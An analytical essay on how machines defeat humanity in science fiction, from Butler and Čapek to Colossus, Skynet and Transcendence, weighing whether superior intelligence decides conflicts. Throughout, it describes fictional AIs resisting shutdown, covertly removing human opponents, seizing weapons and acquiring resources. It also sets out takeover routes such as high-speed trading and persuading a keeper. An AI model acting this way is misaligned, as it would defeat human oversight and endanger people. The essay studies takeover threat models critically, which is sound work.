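# How machines defeat humanity in science fiction, and whether the smarter side must win

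## What does it mean to say that the smarter side must win?

The fear that machines might supplant their makers has been part of science fiction since the 1870s, and novels of open revolt had appeared by 1889. The best-known story of such a revolt today is probably James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), together with its 1991 sequel. The enemy in both is Skynet, a computer network that runs America's nuclear defences. A character in the sequel explains that Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate", meaning that its ability multiplies at every step, and that it becomes self-aware 25 days after going online. In the first film, a soldier from the future recalls that it "decided our fate in a microsecond". *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, quotes both speeches and recommends Skynet as an introduction to real worries about AI.

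Skynet loses the war even though it took only a microsecond to decide to exterminate mankind. According to the first film's opening title card, which Dirks transcribes in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, the machines' war "had raged for decades", yet Skynet has still not finished off people who live in ruins. By 2029 the survivors have broken its defences, so it sends an assassin back through time. Cameron credits a human leader, John Connor, and leaves open whether Skynet lacked factories, fuel, good judgement or something else.

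In many takeover stories (fiction in which machines end human control of the world, or try to), the machine wins because it is cleverer. These stories rest on an assumption that also appears in serious writing about AI, that a large enough advantage in intelligence decides a conflict, whatever the other side owns. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "intelligence", "win" and "owns" mean.

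### Intelligence as good decisions

The intelligence that matters in a war is the ability to make effective decisions, which means judging the situation, foreseeing where each possible action leads, and choosing the one that best serves the aim. Skill at puzzles is a poor guide to this ability. A general who can't finish a crossword but knows which bridge to hold is more intelligent in this sense than one who is only good at crosswords.

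Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar approach. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they propose judging a machine by its effect on the world, whatever people call the ability behind it. They divide that ability into predicting the world and steering it. Prediction, at least, has a standard measure, which they describe in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster loses one point for giving the true outcome a 50% chance and between six and seven points for giving it 1%, so the score penalizes confident errors heavily.

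Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The charge is fair if intelligence simply means the power to get what one wants. Whoever wins is then the smarter side by definition, so the claim that the smarter side must win can never be false, and we learn nothing from it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the opposite complaint about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. It says the biggest problem with his argument is how little he says about what intelligence is.

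One way out is to separate the mind from its means. In *playing taboo with intelligence*, an essay on how to define the word, the test case is a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The money makes its owner far better at achieving goals, yet nobody would say that it made the owner smarter. The essay therefore takes an agent's power to achieve its goals across many settings and divides it by the resources the agent uses:

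intelligence = power to achieve goals ÷ resources used

If intelligence is power divided by resources, then power is intelligence multiplied by resources. A machine ten times as intelligent as its opponent, with a hundredth of the resources, would have a tenth of the power. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is only a way to organize the argument. Still, it implies that an agent with no resources has no power, however intelligent it is, which is a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence is enough. They can reply that a clever enough agent can gain resources by earning, stealing or building them, or by persuading people to hand them over, and so increase its power. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is about how far and how fast that could go.

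### Better, faster, more numerous

A machine could outthink people in several ways, and writers seldom specify which they mean. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes the three advantages he distinguishes. A mind has an advantage in *quality* if it can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed, just as a dog could not understand a legal contract however long it had. A mind has an advantage in *cognitive speed* if it does what a human mind does, but faster. Bostrom estimates that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. Machines could also have an advantage in *number of copies*, since people can duplicate software but not an experienced general.

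These advantages are not fully interchangeable. In the guide's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, explains why with two calculations. A long column of numbers splits easily among many processors, which add pairs and then add the results. Extra processors don't speed up calculating the paths of three bodies pulling on one another through space, because each step needs the answer to the one before.

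Economists represent the same difficulty with an exponent. In a growth model by Charles Jones, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers raised to a power, λ, which is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate effort and get in each other's way. If λ were one half, a million copies would still make discoveries a thousand times as fast as one copy. Copies could also help a would-be conqueror by all sharing the same goals, which no human army has fully done. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects the advantages to arrive together, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines millions of copies of one powerful system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

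A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every mental task, including strategy and invention. One route to it is an *intelligence explosion*. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord shows that such growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

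### Speed of thought and speed of action

A mind that thinks very fast would still have to wait for events in the physical world. A scene that Bostrom uses to convey how quick such a mind would be also shows how long it would wait. In the passage, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes, a mind running at ten thousand times human speed sees a friend drop a teacup. It watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A fall from table height takes about four tenths of a second, so the wait would be closer to a little over an hour.

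Thinking faster does not make concrete harden faster. Engineers usually allow it 28 days to reach its design strength, so a mind a thousand times faster than ours would wait the equivalent of about 77 years for a single foundation. When negotiating with a human being, the same mind would wait the equivalent of well over an hour for the end of a five-second sentence.

According to Sandberg's general rule, a controller that sends a command to a machine of size L must wait at least 2Lf/v clock ticks for a response, where v is the signal's speed and f is the number of times the controller's clock ticks per second. If the clock runs ten times faster, the controller waits ten times as many ticks for the same machine to move. This minimum assumes the machine responds instantly, and in practice large machines respond more slowly than small ones. Very fast minds therefore work best with small devices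 close by.

A defender of machine superiority can reasonably answer that 77 years of planning are worth having even if only one foundation gets built in that time, because the plan for the building will be superb. Some contests also run entirely at electronic speed, and Sandberg notes that in finance the agent that reacts first can take the whole prize. A fast mind would presumably look for contests like that. But Sandberg also warns that a fast decision may be a poor one because it was based on little data. Another decade of subjective thought would not locate an enemy's submarines, for example, unless someone also went to look for them.

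### What the other side owns

*Material resources* are what thinking has to work with: people, energy, raw materials, machines, weapons and the places that make them. In a long war, the most important of these are the *industrial base*, meaning the factories, skilled workers and supply chains that turn materials into goods and weapons. The industrial base limits what even brilliant inventors can achieve. An opinion article in The Hill cites Nazi Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles, which had revolutionary propulsion but killed significantly fewer British civilians than ordinary bombing did. Some historians think the missiles were a strategic mistake because they took industrial capacity from conventional arms that Germany needed more. *Mobilisation* is the redirection of a whole society's people, factories and money to a single struggle, as when American car plants switched to making tanks and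 aircraft in 1942. Because of mobilisation, a country's strength on the first day of a war can be a bad guide to its strength in the third year.

Bostrom calls a lead that makes all this irrelevant a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The other advantages could include money, allies or weapons as well as intelligence. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is relative, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The definition doesn't explain how to gain such an advantage, and Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes examining the possible routes one at a time, asking how plausible each is and whether it needs known technology, such as drones, or a fundamental breakthrough, such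 as nanotechnology.

### Extinction, subjection and dependence

"Humanity loses" can mean at least three things, and *The Terminator* includes all of them. People first give Skynet control of their missiles because it runs them so well. Skynet then tries to kill everyone, and its machines round up survivors for forced labour. Each outcome requires something different from the machine.

A machine needs a sufficiently terrible weapon to cause human extinction. If it is to survive afterward, it also needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews that can operate without people. An AI that destroyed humanity and shut down a month later, when the power grid failed, would have caused extinction without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Destroying humanity may be much easier than dominating it, and threatening to destroy it is easier still.

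Under subjection, people survive but must obey the machine. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and offers mankind a choice between peace under its rule and death. Such a ruler must keep watching and punishing people for as long as it rules, and it must keep control of whatever makes its threats credible. But it also keeps the human workforce, so it doesn't have to find another way to do the work of several billion people.

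Dependence involves no war. People hand over their work and decisions to machines because the machines do them better, until they can no longer take them back. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard men from harm end up forbidding nearly everything that makes life worth living. Here intelligence matters because it makes the machines useful, and their owners supply the factories themselves. The assumption that the smarter side wins is about conflict, so it hardly applies, except that a society heavily dependent on machines would start any later conflict at a severe disadvantage. Even a sound argument that people will come to rely on AI would not establish whether AI could beat them in a war.

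### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the assumption, that the smarter side wins from any starting position, is false, because a mind sealed in a box with no way to affect anything can't win. Its defenders need a more careful version, in which the mind has some way to act, however slight, and the gap in intelligence is large enough. This could mean that a single level of intelligence is enough to overcome every handicap, or only that some level is enough for each handicap, with a worse position requiring a larger gap. The second claim is easier to believe but much less frightening, because the level required might be higher than any mind can reach.

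The weak form of the assumption is that intelligence helps, and may decide an otherwise even contest. Almost nobody disputes this. Games that start from equal positions support it, as do wars between states of similar size in which the better-led side won. But we can't infer from it how much intelligence is needed to overcome a given material disadvantage.

The strong form needs that exchange rate, and evidence for it has to come from lopsided contests. Some comes from chess games played at *odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and from wars in which a skilled army met a much larger one. The economic question of whether an AI with little could acquire its own factories and workers is also relevant. A RAND Corporation analysis, as reported in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, suggests that numbers can beat quality.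 In its mathematical model, 950 cheap drones always defeat 300 superb autonomous fighters, even though each fighter can shoot down nine enemies for every one lost. This counts against superior weapons more than against superior minds, since choosing to order the drones was the smarter decision.

Historical defeats of the cleverer side are similarly hard to use as evidence against the strong form. Its believers can always reply that the gap in ability was too small, since the best human general is not far from the average one compared with the gap they have in mind. That reply should make them uneasy, because it could dismiss any possible defeat. Their better argument is about how a mind that starts with very little could turn it into a great deal.

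## How did machines defeat humanity in the first stories?

In the earliest takeover stories, people have already handed the machines nearly everything, so the machines don't have to build up power from a small start. By the time anyone worries, the machines are doing the work, carrying the rifles, or running the water and the lights. Some are also smarter than their owners, but in most stories written before about 1960 that matters less than one would expect.

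### Butler's domesticated humans

Samuel Butler was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he first wrote a newspaper dialogue for and against the theory and then, in June 1863, a letter applying it to machinery. In that letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler argues that we are building the creature that will succeed mankind as master of the earth. People keep and improve the machines that serve them well, so usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

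Butler's machines need not think to gain power over humanity. He expects them to acquire a self-regulating power that will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race", though it may be nothing like intellect. They gain ground because every year more people spend their lives tending them. In the end people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and Butler supposes that people will be quite comfortable. The machines will have good reason to treat them kindly, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. If mankind died out, he writes, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals.

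He then calls for war to the death against every machine, and remarks that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

Butler recalls in a preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the novel, the Erewhonians have already fought the war against machines. When a traveller reaches their country they lock him up, and his watch offends them more than anything else about him. Centuries earlier, a professor had persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race, and they destroyed every kind invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settled on by haggling. The professor thinks machines may one day become conscious, but to show that the danger is already present, he points to the number of people living in bondage to machines. He reckons that if every machine and tool vanished overnight, mankind would be extinct in six weeks.

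The war over the professor's book killed half the population. It was fought entirely between people, machinists against anti-machinists, and the machines' only strength was the number of people willing to fight their neighbours to keep them.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers assumed he was mocking Darwin, but he denied it in another preface. The computing pioneer Alan Turing later borrowed Butler's conclusion for machines that really could think.

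### Cheap workers, then cheap soldiers

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its robots are made of a flesh-like substance, which the factory mixes in troughs, enough for a thousand robots at a time. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted a product, so he designed a version of the human being without anything a worker could do without. In the English version (Čapek, 1923), the factory's general manager, Harry Domin, says the best worker is "the one that is the cheapest".

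Falling prices drive much of the play's plot. A robot costs 150 dollars, clothes included, down from ten thousand fifteen years earlier. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run and replaces two and a half workmen, so any factory that refuses to buy robots will go bankrupt. The company has put half a million of them on the Argentine pampas to grow corn. Domin expects goods to become almost free within ten years and sincerely believes this will end poverty.

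People arm the robots in the ten years between the first act and the second. American workers revolt and smash the machines that took their jobs, so someone gives the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then buy robots as infantry. A newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in an occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. Meanwhile, women have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and Dr Gall, the company's head of research, says the public would stone anyone who proposed stopping.

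In the revolt, the robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The takeover is quick because robots already work on most of these. Their manifesto orders them to kill all mankind but save the factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and then return to work.

The managers of the company's island factory have heard nothing from the outside world for a week. They take heart when the mail boat docks at exactly eleven-thirty, because they assume a boat on schedule means people are still in charge. The boat is carrying bales of the robots' manifesto, and by the afternoon robots are unloading guns from it. The timely arrival is the closest the revolt comes to a clever trick, and the company's engineer attributes it to habit, because robots are always punctual.

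### What Radius's brain was for

One robot in the play, Radius, does have a better brain than any human's. Gall gave it to him while secretly altering a few hundred robots at the request of Helena, Domin's wife. Helena puts Radius in charge of the library so he can read everything. He tells her he wants to be master over people, and in the last act he leads the attack on the house.

The robots in *R.U.R.* win, but the timing suggests that Radius's superior intelligence is not the reason. On the morning the boat arrives, he is tied up in the house after a fit of smashing statues, and news of the revolt is already a week old. He invents no weapon, and he joins a war that other robots have nearly finished. At one point the engineer aims at him, and Helena begs the engineer not to fire. Shooting Radius might have saved the people in the house, though probably not for long, and it would not have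 helped Europe.

The case for the altered minds as the cause of the revolt is a little stronger in David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R*. In that version, Gall has sold another altered robot, Damon, to a firm in Le Havre, where the revolt begins. Damon later heads the robots' government. The 1923 English version merges two of the robots, according to Seton Hill University's guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, so English audiences missed this clue.

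With the robots at the railings, the managers argue over what went wrong. Gall blames himself, because his changes made the robots irritable and aware of their own strength. Busman, who keeps the accounts, asks how many he changed, works out that it was about one in a million, and says so few can't have mattered. He blames "the number" of robots, saying the company made too many because the world kept ordering them.

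Busman is too quick to dismiss the ringleaders, since one in a million may be plenty when the rest are used to following orders. His arithmetic is also odd. If the few hundred altered robots are one in a million, there are a few hundred million robots. After the war the robots say that eight million of them have died in a year and that none will be left in twenty years, which suggests about 160 million. Both totals are far below the real world's population in 1920, which was nearly two billion. One of the managers says that robots outnumber people by a thousand to one, but that fits the island, with its thirty-odd humans and hundred thousand robots, much better than the planet.

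The figures in a melodrama need not be exact, but if these are even roughly right, the robots were outnumbered and won because of the jobs they held. They were the infantry, sailors and factory workers, and the people they attacked had largely forgotten how to do this work.

Gall's changes seem to explain why the robots wanted to fight. Domin says even the ordinary model has "an enormously developed intelligence", and for many years ordinary robots used it to type letters and sweep streets. They would walk into the stamping mill, where the company grinds up faulty robots, if someone told them to. A robot that obedient could be very intelligent and still never trouble anyone.

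### The burnt formula

The managers did have one strong advantage. Robots could not breed and lasted twenty years at most, and the only instructions for making them were in old Rossum's manuscript, in Domin's safe. Domin planned to sail away with it and wait, expecting the robots to beg for terms within a month. It was a good plan, probably the best in the play, and it relied on controlling something the robots could not replace.

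The managers' plan fails because the robots capture their gunboat and Helena burns both copies of the manuscript that same morning, hoping that people will start having children again if the factory closes. Busman then tries to buy the robots off with half a billion in banknotes and cheques, but dies when he touches the fence his own side has electrified. The fence stops working when the robots take the power station.

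The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal, have nine million spindles turning, and have run out of room for the goods. But the robot-making machines turn out only shapeless lumps. The robots offer Alquist the earth in exchange for the formula, but he tells them he is only a builder. Their manifesto had told them to save the mines and railways but not the chemists, and they have killed Gall, who had thought he might recover the secret through years of experiments.

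If intelligence means foreseeing the results of each action, the robots were poor strategists, and the best brain in the world did not help them when they needed it. Modern writers similarly argue that an AI that killed its suppliers too early would doom itself. Čapek lets life continue at the end, when two of Gall's robots fall in love and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

### Workers or superior beings?

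*R.U.R.* can easily be read as a play about labour more than about robots. The company sells its robots as cheap labour, and Helena first arrives on behalf of a league that wants to free them, much like an abolitionist visiting a plantation. The rebels address the "Robots of the world", which clearly echoed *The Communist Manifesto* in 1920, three years after the Russian Revolution, and Radius spares the one man who does manual work.

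SF Encyclopedia's *Automation* links such stories to an old worry that people justify their existence by working and would be redundant in a world without work. Alquist has this worry when Domin promises him paradise.

HiLobrow's *Radium Age AI* (2022) quotes an older story in which a machine asks its owner, a man named Hyde, for wages, arguing that he pays the human "hands" who only wait on it. Hyde agrees that his fortunes depend on the machine, but refuses because the market is full of others that would do the same work. The machine's argument is good, but it has no bargaining power because Hyde can replace it. Čapek's robots have power because no other labour is left to replace them, not because they argue better than Hyde's machine did.

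The labour reading doesn't fit the play completely. Radius refuses to work for a master, as a rebellious worker might, but he also wants to be master over people, and the robots' first act after the revolution is to go back to work, making cloth that nobody will wear. Real workers have not usually wanted these things. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Radius tells him to read history, and in Wyllie's translation another robot says "You gave us weapons." The robots seem to have learned domination from their owners.

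The other reading, that superior beings replaced inferior ones, rests mostly on claims by characters who have reason to exaggerate. The manifesto declares robots stronger and more intelligent than man, and Domin says much the same when he is selling them. The events of the play give the claim less support. After a public discussion in London in which Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part, Čapek complained that critics were too taken with the robots. Seton Hill University quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men".

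I think the labour reading explains how the robots win, and superiority explains at most why they tried.

 It explains much less in the stories where the machines have no grievance and never rebel.

### Servants nobody can dismiss

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* was published in 1909, more than a decade before *R.U.R.*, and contains no war. People live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room, and the Machine brings them food, music, medical care and conversation. They have forgotten that human beings built it, and some have begun to pray to it. Few want to leave. When a young man named Kuno finds a way up to the surface, the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back down, but it rarely has to use force. The society also kills babies who look likely to grow up strong, because strength is of no use in the small rooms.

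Then the Machine breaks down. The music develops odd noises, the bathwater begins to smell, the beds stop arriving, and finally the air and light fail and everyone below dies. Forster hints at the cause, though Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops*, a review, remarks that he doesn't go into it. Over the generations, each attendant had come to know only one part of the Machine and nobody understood the whole, so people served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the repair apparatus itself broke, nobody could fix it.

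The Machine defeats nearly all of humanity, leaving only a few outcasts alive on the surface, and Forster never has to give it a mind. It has no plan and gains nothing. People die because they have lost every other way of staying alive, much as the professor in *Erewhon* predicted when he said humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost its machines.

In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (*Weird Tales*, September 1929), which HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots* includes in its survey, humans die out after machines replace them at work. Over three episodes, each set further in the future, machines take over people's jobs and then their place in the world. Wright needs no uprising, because a species with nothing left to do dwindles. The machines do have to be better than people at each job, but that is a much smaller advantage than being better at war.

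In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines are smarter and much more frightening. Underhill sells household robots in a small American town, where a new company opens nearby and offers free trials of a far better model, the humanoid. Householders sign over their property in return for perfect service. Competitors, including Underhill, fail, and the humanoids soon run everything, even forbidding him to shave himself because razors are sharp.

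The humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, is lodging in Underhill's house. He built them after his discoveries led to a terrible war. He no longer trusted people, so he made sure no one could change their orders or switch them off. A single mind on a distant planet runs all of them. Sledge tries to destroy it from Underhill's workshop but fails. After a brain operation, he wakes up cheerful and unaware that he invented anything.

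Williamson's humanoids are clever. They can build anything, and they see through Sledge, their maker. But they win with a good product and a safeguard that works too well, and they already own the town by the time anybody wants to fight them. They would have had a harder time if Sledge had left himself a way to stop them, or if their customers had read the contract.

### The machines that plan

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his book *I, Robot*, comes closest to a victory by intelligence. Four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, one for each region. Engineers designed the first brain, used it to design a better one, and repeated this ten times, so no person can now follow the Machines' reasoning. The Machines have ended war and unemployment. They work out how much steel to make and where, and managers follow the advice because it has always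 been good. They have no armies and, strictly speaking, give no orders.

Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a few people lose their jobs. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that a movement opposed to the Machines is feeding them false data or ignoring their instructions. He consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who explains that the Machines already allow for managers who disobey, so disobedience alone could not cause the errors. She concludes that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots may not harm human beings, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They have decided that humanity would suffer without them, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence while doing each of them as little damage as they can.

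The Machines win a contest of wits before their opponents know it has started. But their intelligence wins only because people have already made them advisers. If nobody had asked for their advice, they could not have removed a single manager from his job, however brilliant the advice was. Asimov doesn't show how a clever adviser becomes indispensable, which is what we would need to know to judge whether intelligence alone is enough.

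Calvin doesn't think people lose much by this either. Byerley finds the idea horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful, because mankind was always at the mercy of economic forces it didn't understand, and now something understands them. Byerley had asked the Machines what was going wrong, and they replied that it couldn't be explained. Calvin suspects they were sparing his pride.

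## When did the winning machine become a superior mind?

In Asimov's 1950 story, the Machines could out-think everyone who consulted them. Alan Turing made a similar prediction about real machines in a 1951 talk. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we would have to "expect the machines to take control" at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

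Turing kept Butler's ending but changed its cause from people's dependence on machines to the machines' superior thinking. He expected intellectuals to object because they would lose their jobs. In earlier fiction, mostly factory workers had that worry.

Over the next twenty years or so fiction made the same change, and scientists had some part in it.

### Good, Kubrick and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained how machines might pull so far ahead. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected this machine to set off an intelligence explosion and to be the last invention anyone needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Humanity's safety would then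 depend on the machine's own advice. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised this point outside science fiction.

Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computing for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. If Good explained his theory, little of it appears in the film. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, doesn't design a successor or become more intelligent. It is able to kill four of the five astronauts aboard because it runs their ship, including the life support and the small craft they use outside.

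Vernor Vinge was both a mathematician and a science fiction novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He calls its arrival the Singularity, because our existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He thought science fiction writers may have felt the effect first, as those who tried to work out where technology was heading kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future".

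Part of that wall is that an author can't easily write the plans of a character far cleverer than the author. Vinge thinks most speculation imagines a mind that is merely faster than ours, not one of higher quality. A novelist can show speed, but the easiest way to show anything beyond it is probably to give the machine missiles.

Vinge thought that even a mind that was faster than ours but no smarter would be hard to lock up. He asked us to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than we do. We could do ten years of planning in about five minutes of their time.

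### Machines already in charge of the weapons

Vinge also suggested that a large computer network could simply "wake up". Arthur C. Clarke had used the idea in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in 1964. In the story, satellites have joined the world's telephone exchanges into one network, whose switches act like the neurons of a brain. One day in 1975 every telephone on earth rings, and the sound is the cry of a newborn mind. The network begins to interfere with military systems, and by the time the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, the satellites no longer obey them.

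Clarke's machine has the mind of a baby when it wins. It might have become a genius later, but its advantage at that point is that people have already connected everything to it.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the machine is a government computer. In the 1970 film, its designer, Charles Forbin, has deliberately sealed it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat, so that nobody can sabotage it or switch it off. The President gives Colossus control of the country's nuclear missiles and announces the perfect defence system. Colossus first reports that there is a second system, a Soviet computer called Guardian, which the CIA had failed to recognise. The two computers ask to be linked. They start with the multiplication table and are soon exchanging mathematics that no human can follow.

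When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments quickly restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. After that, people obey the computers. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer because the computers would otherwise attack Moscow.

Forbin concludes that Colossus has no real power except its missiles, so American and Soviet crews begin replacing the detonators with dummies, a job that should take three years. Colossus notices but says nothing. During a worldwide broadcast, it detonates two of the missiles in their silos, killing thousands of people to teach the rest not to interfere.

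Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has no bargaining. During a third world war, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a vast underground computer because the war has become too complicated for people to run. The American computer becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, calls itself AM and kills everyone on earth except five people, whom it tortures for the next 109 years. AM can reshape their bodies and keep them alive indefinitely, but it can't raise the dead, so they can escape only by dying. Ellison explained AM's hatred as frustration at having a mind and great powers while still being a mass of metal and gauges that couldn't go anywhere.

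In *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese tells Skynet's history in a few lines, describing a defence computer "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". In the sequel, a company called Cyberdyne first supplies computers that fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires its missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian reply to kill its enemies in America.

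### Who gave the machine its power?

The table sets these four stories beside three that came before them and two later ones. All nine are well known.

| Work | The machine's mental advantage | What it controls when it strikes | Who gave it that control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Slight: a few hundred robots have improved minds | Guns, ships, railways, factories | Employers and governments that bought robots | Robots kill all but one man, then begin to die out |
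| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | One central mind that sees through its maker | Household work, then whole towns | Customers who signed over their property, and an inventor who left no off switch | People live on under constant supervision |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Reasoning no person can follow | Nothing directly; managers act on its advice | The world's governments | The Machines quietly rule |
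| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) | A newborn mind as large as the telephone network | Telephones, satellites, military systems | The people who joined up the network | The network takes over |
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | Mathematics beyond human understanding; detects plots | American missiles, and Soviet ones through Guardian | The two governments | Colossus rules the world |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Vast knowledge; absorbs its two rivals | The arsenals of three superpowers | The governments fighting the war | AM kills all but five people |
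| *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | Learns at an ever faster rate | American nuclear missiles | The US government | Billions die; the survivors defeat Skynet in 2029 |
| *The Matrix* (1999), with *The Animatrix* (2003) | Makes better and cheaper goods than human industry | Its own city, factories and army | Nobody: exiled machines built them | Machines win and keep people in a simulated world |
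| *Transcendence* (2014) | An uploaded human mind that rewrites itself | The internet, a private laboratory, microscopic robots | Its maker's wife, then the financial markets | The machine dies, and so does modern technology |

In seven of the nine stories, people had handed over whatever the machine needed before it moved against them. Colossus, AM and Skynet received weapons that could kill a large part of humanity in an afternoon, and they received them before they became superior minds. Colossus outgrows its design only after the President has sealed the mountain, AM is already running a war when it wakes up, and Skynet has had the missiles for 25 days when it becomes self-aware. None of them had to work out how to get a nuclear arsenal, which would have been the difficult part.

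So these plots attribute to intellect what the machines achieved with weapons. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) also controls America's missiles, but it is no genius. It can't tell a simulated war from a real one until the last few minutes, yet it comes almost as close to destroying the world as Skynet does.

Intelligence does help the machine in each story. A less intelligent computer than Colossus would have missed the dummy detonators, and Forbin would have had his three years. Skynet's choice of target is also clever, because it turns an arsenal it doesn't control against its enemies. But any officer who had studied nuclear deterrence could have predicted the Russian reply. Skynet's problems start after the missiles launch. Reese says that automated factories build its patrol machines, but nobody explains who built the factories, or who mines the metal for them after a nuclear war. If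 Skynet worked that out, it was a greater feat than the attack, and it happens off screen.

These machines arguably got their weapons through ability, which gives some support to the view that superior intelligence wins. Congress funds Skynet because the unmanned bombers have performed so well, and the President trusts Colossus because he thinks a machine will judge better than he would. A real handover would probably begin the same way. But this ability is skill at an assigned job, which falls far short of superintelligence, and the people who handed over control could have refused.

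Scholars who criticize these films usually object to the machines' motives. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, faults *The Terminator* for its malevolent machines and argues that a real superintelligence would be dangerous because it would be indifferent to us. Eden praises *2001* for its subtler and more rational machine. The objection to malevolence seems right, but it doesn't explain how a machine would defeat us. An indifferent machine would need weapons, or something equally effective, just as much as a hateful one.

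### The machine that plays the stock market

*Transcendence* comes closest to showing a mind that acquires its own resources. Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an anti-technology group shoots him with a radioactive bullet. His wife Evelyn, also a scientist, steals processors from their laboratory and copies his mind into them. The copy starts to rewrite its own code. According to a review in The New Atlantis, once online it makes millions overnight by high-speed trading and spends the money on an underground laboratory outside a poor desert town. Two years later it can heal the sick with microscopic robots and take control of the patients.

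It made sense for Caster's copy to start with trading, where a very fast mind has an edge and doesn't need hands. It can then use the money to buy solar panels and building work from people who need not know who they are working for. Its route from intelligence to property is the most believable of any machine in the table, at least until it reaches the laboratory.

The machine still needs Evelyn. She connects it to the internet just before the attackers reach the abandoned schoolhouse where she is hiding, and she hires the builders. In the usual version of this story, according to The New Atlantis, the machine talks its keeper out of shutting it down. Here it hardly has to persuade Evelyn, who believes it is her husband and might not have released a copy of a stranger's mind.

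The laboratory's inventions are harder to accept than the trading. The microscopic robots repair bullet wounds in moments, but the reviewer points out that such work would need a source of energy and would give off enough heat to cook the surrounding flesh. At this stage the film assumes that a clever mind could build anything.

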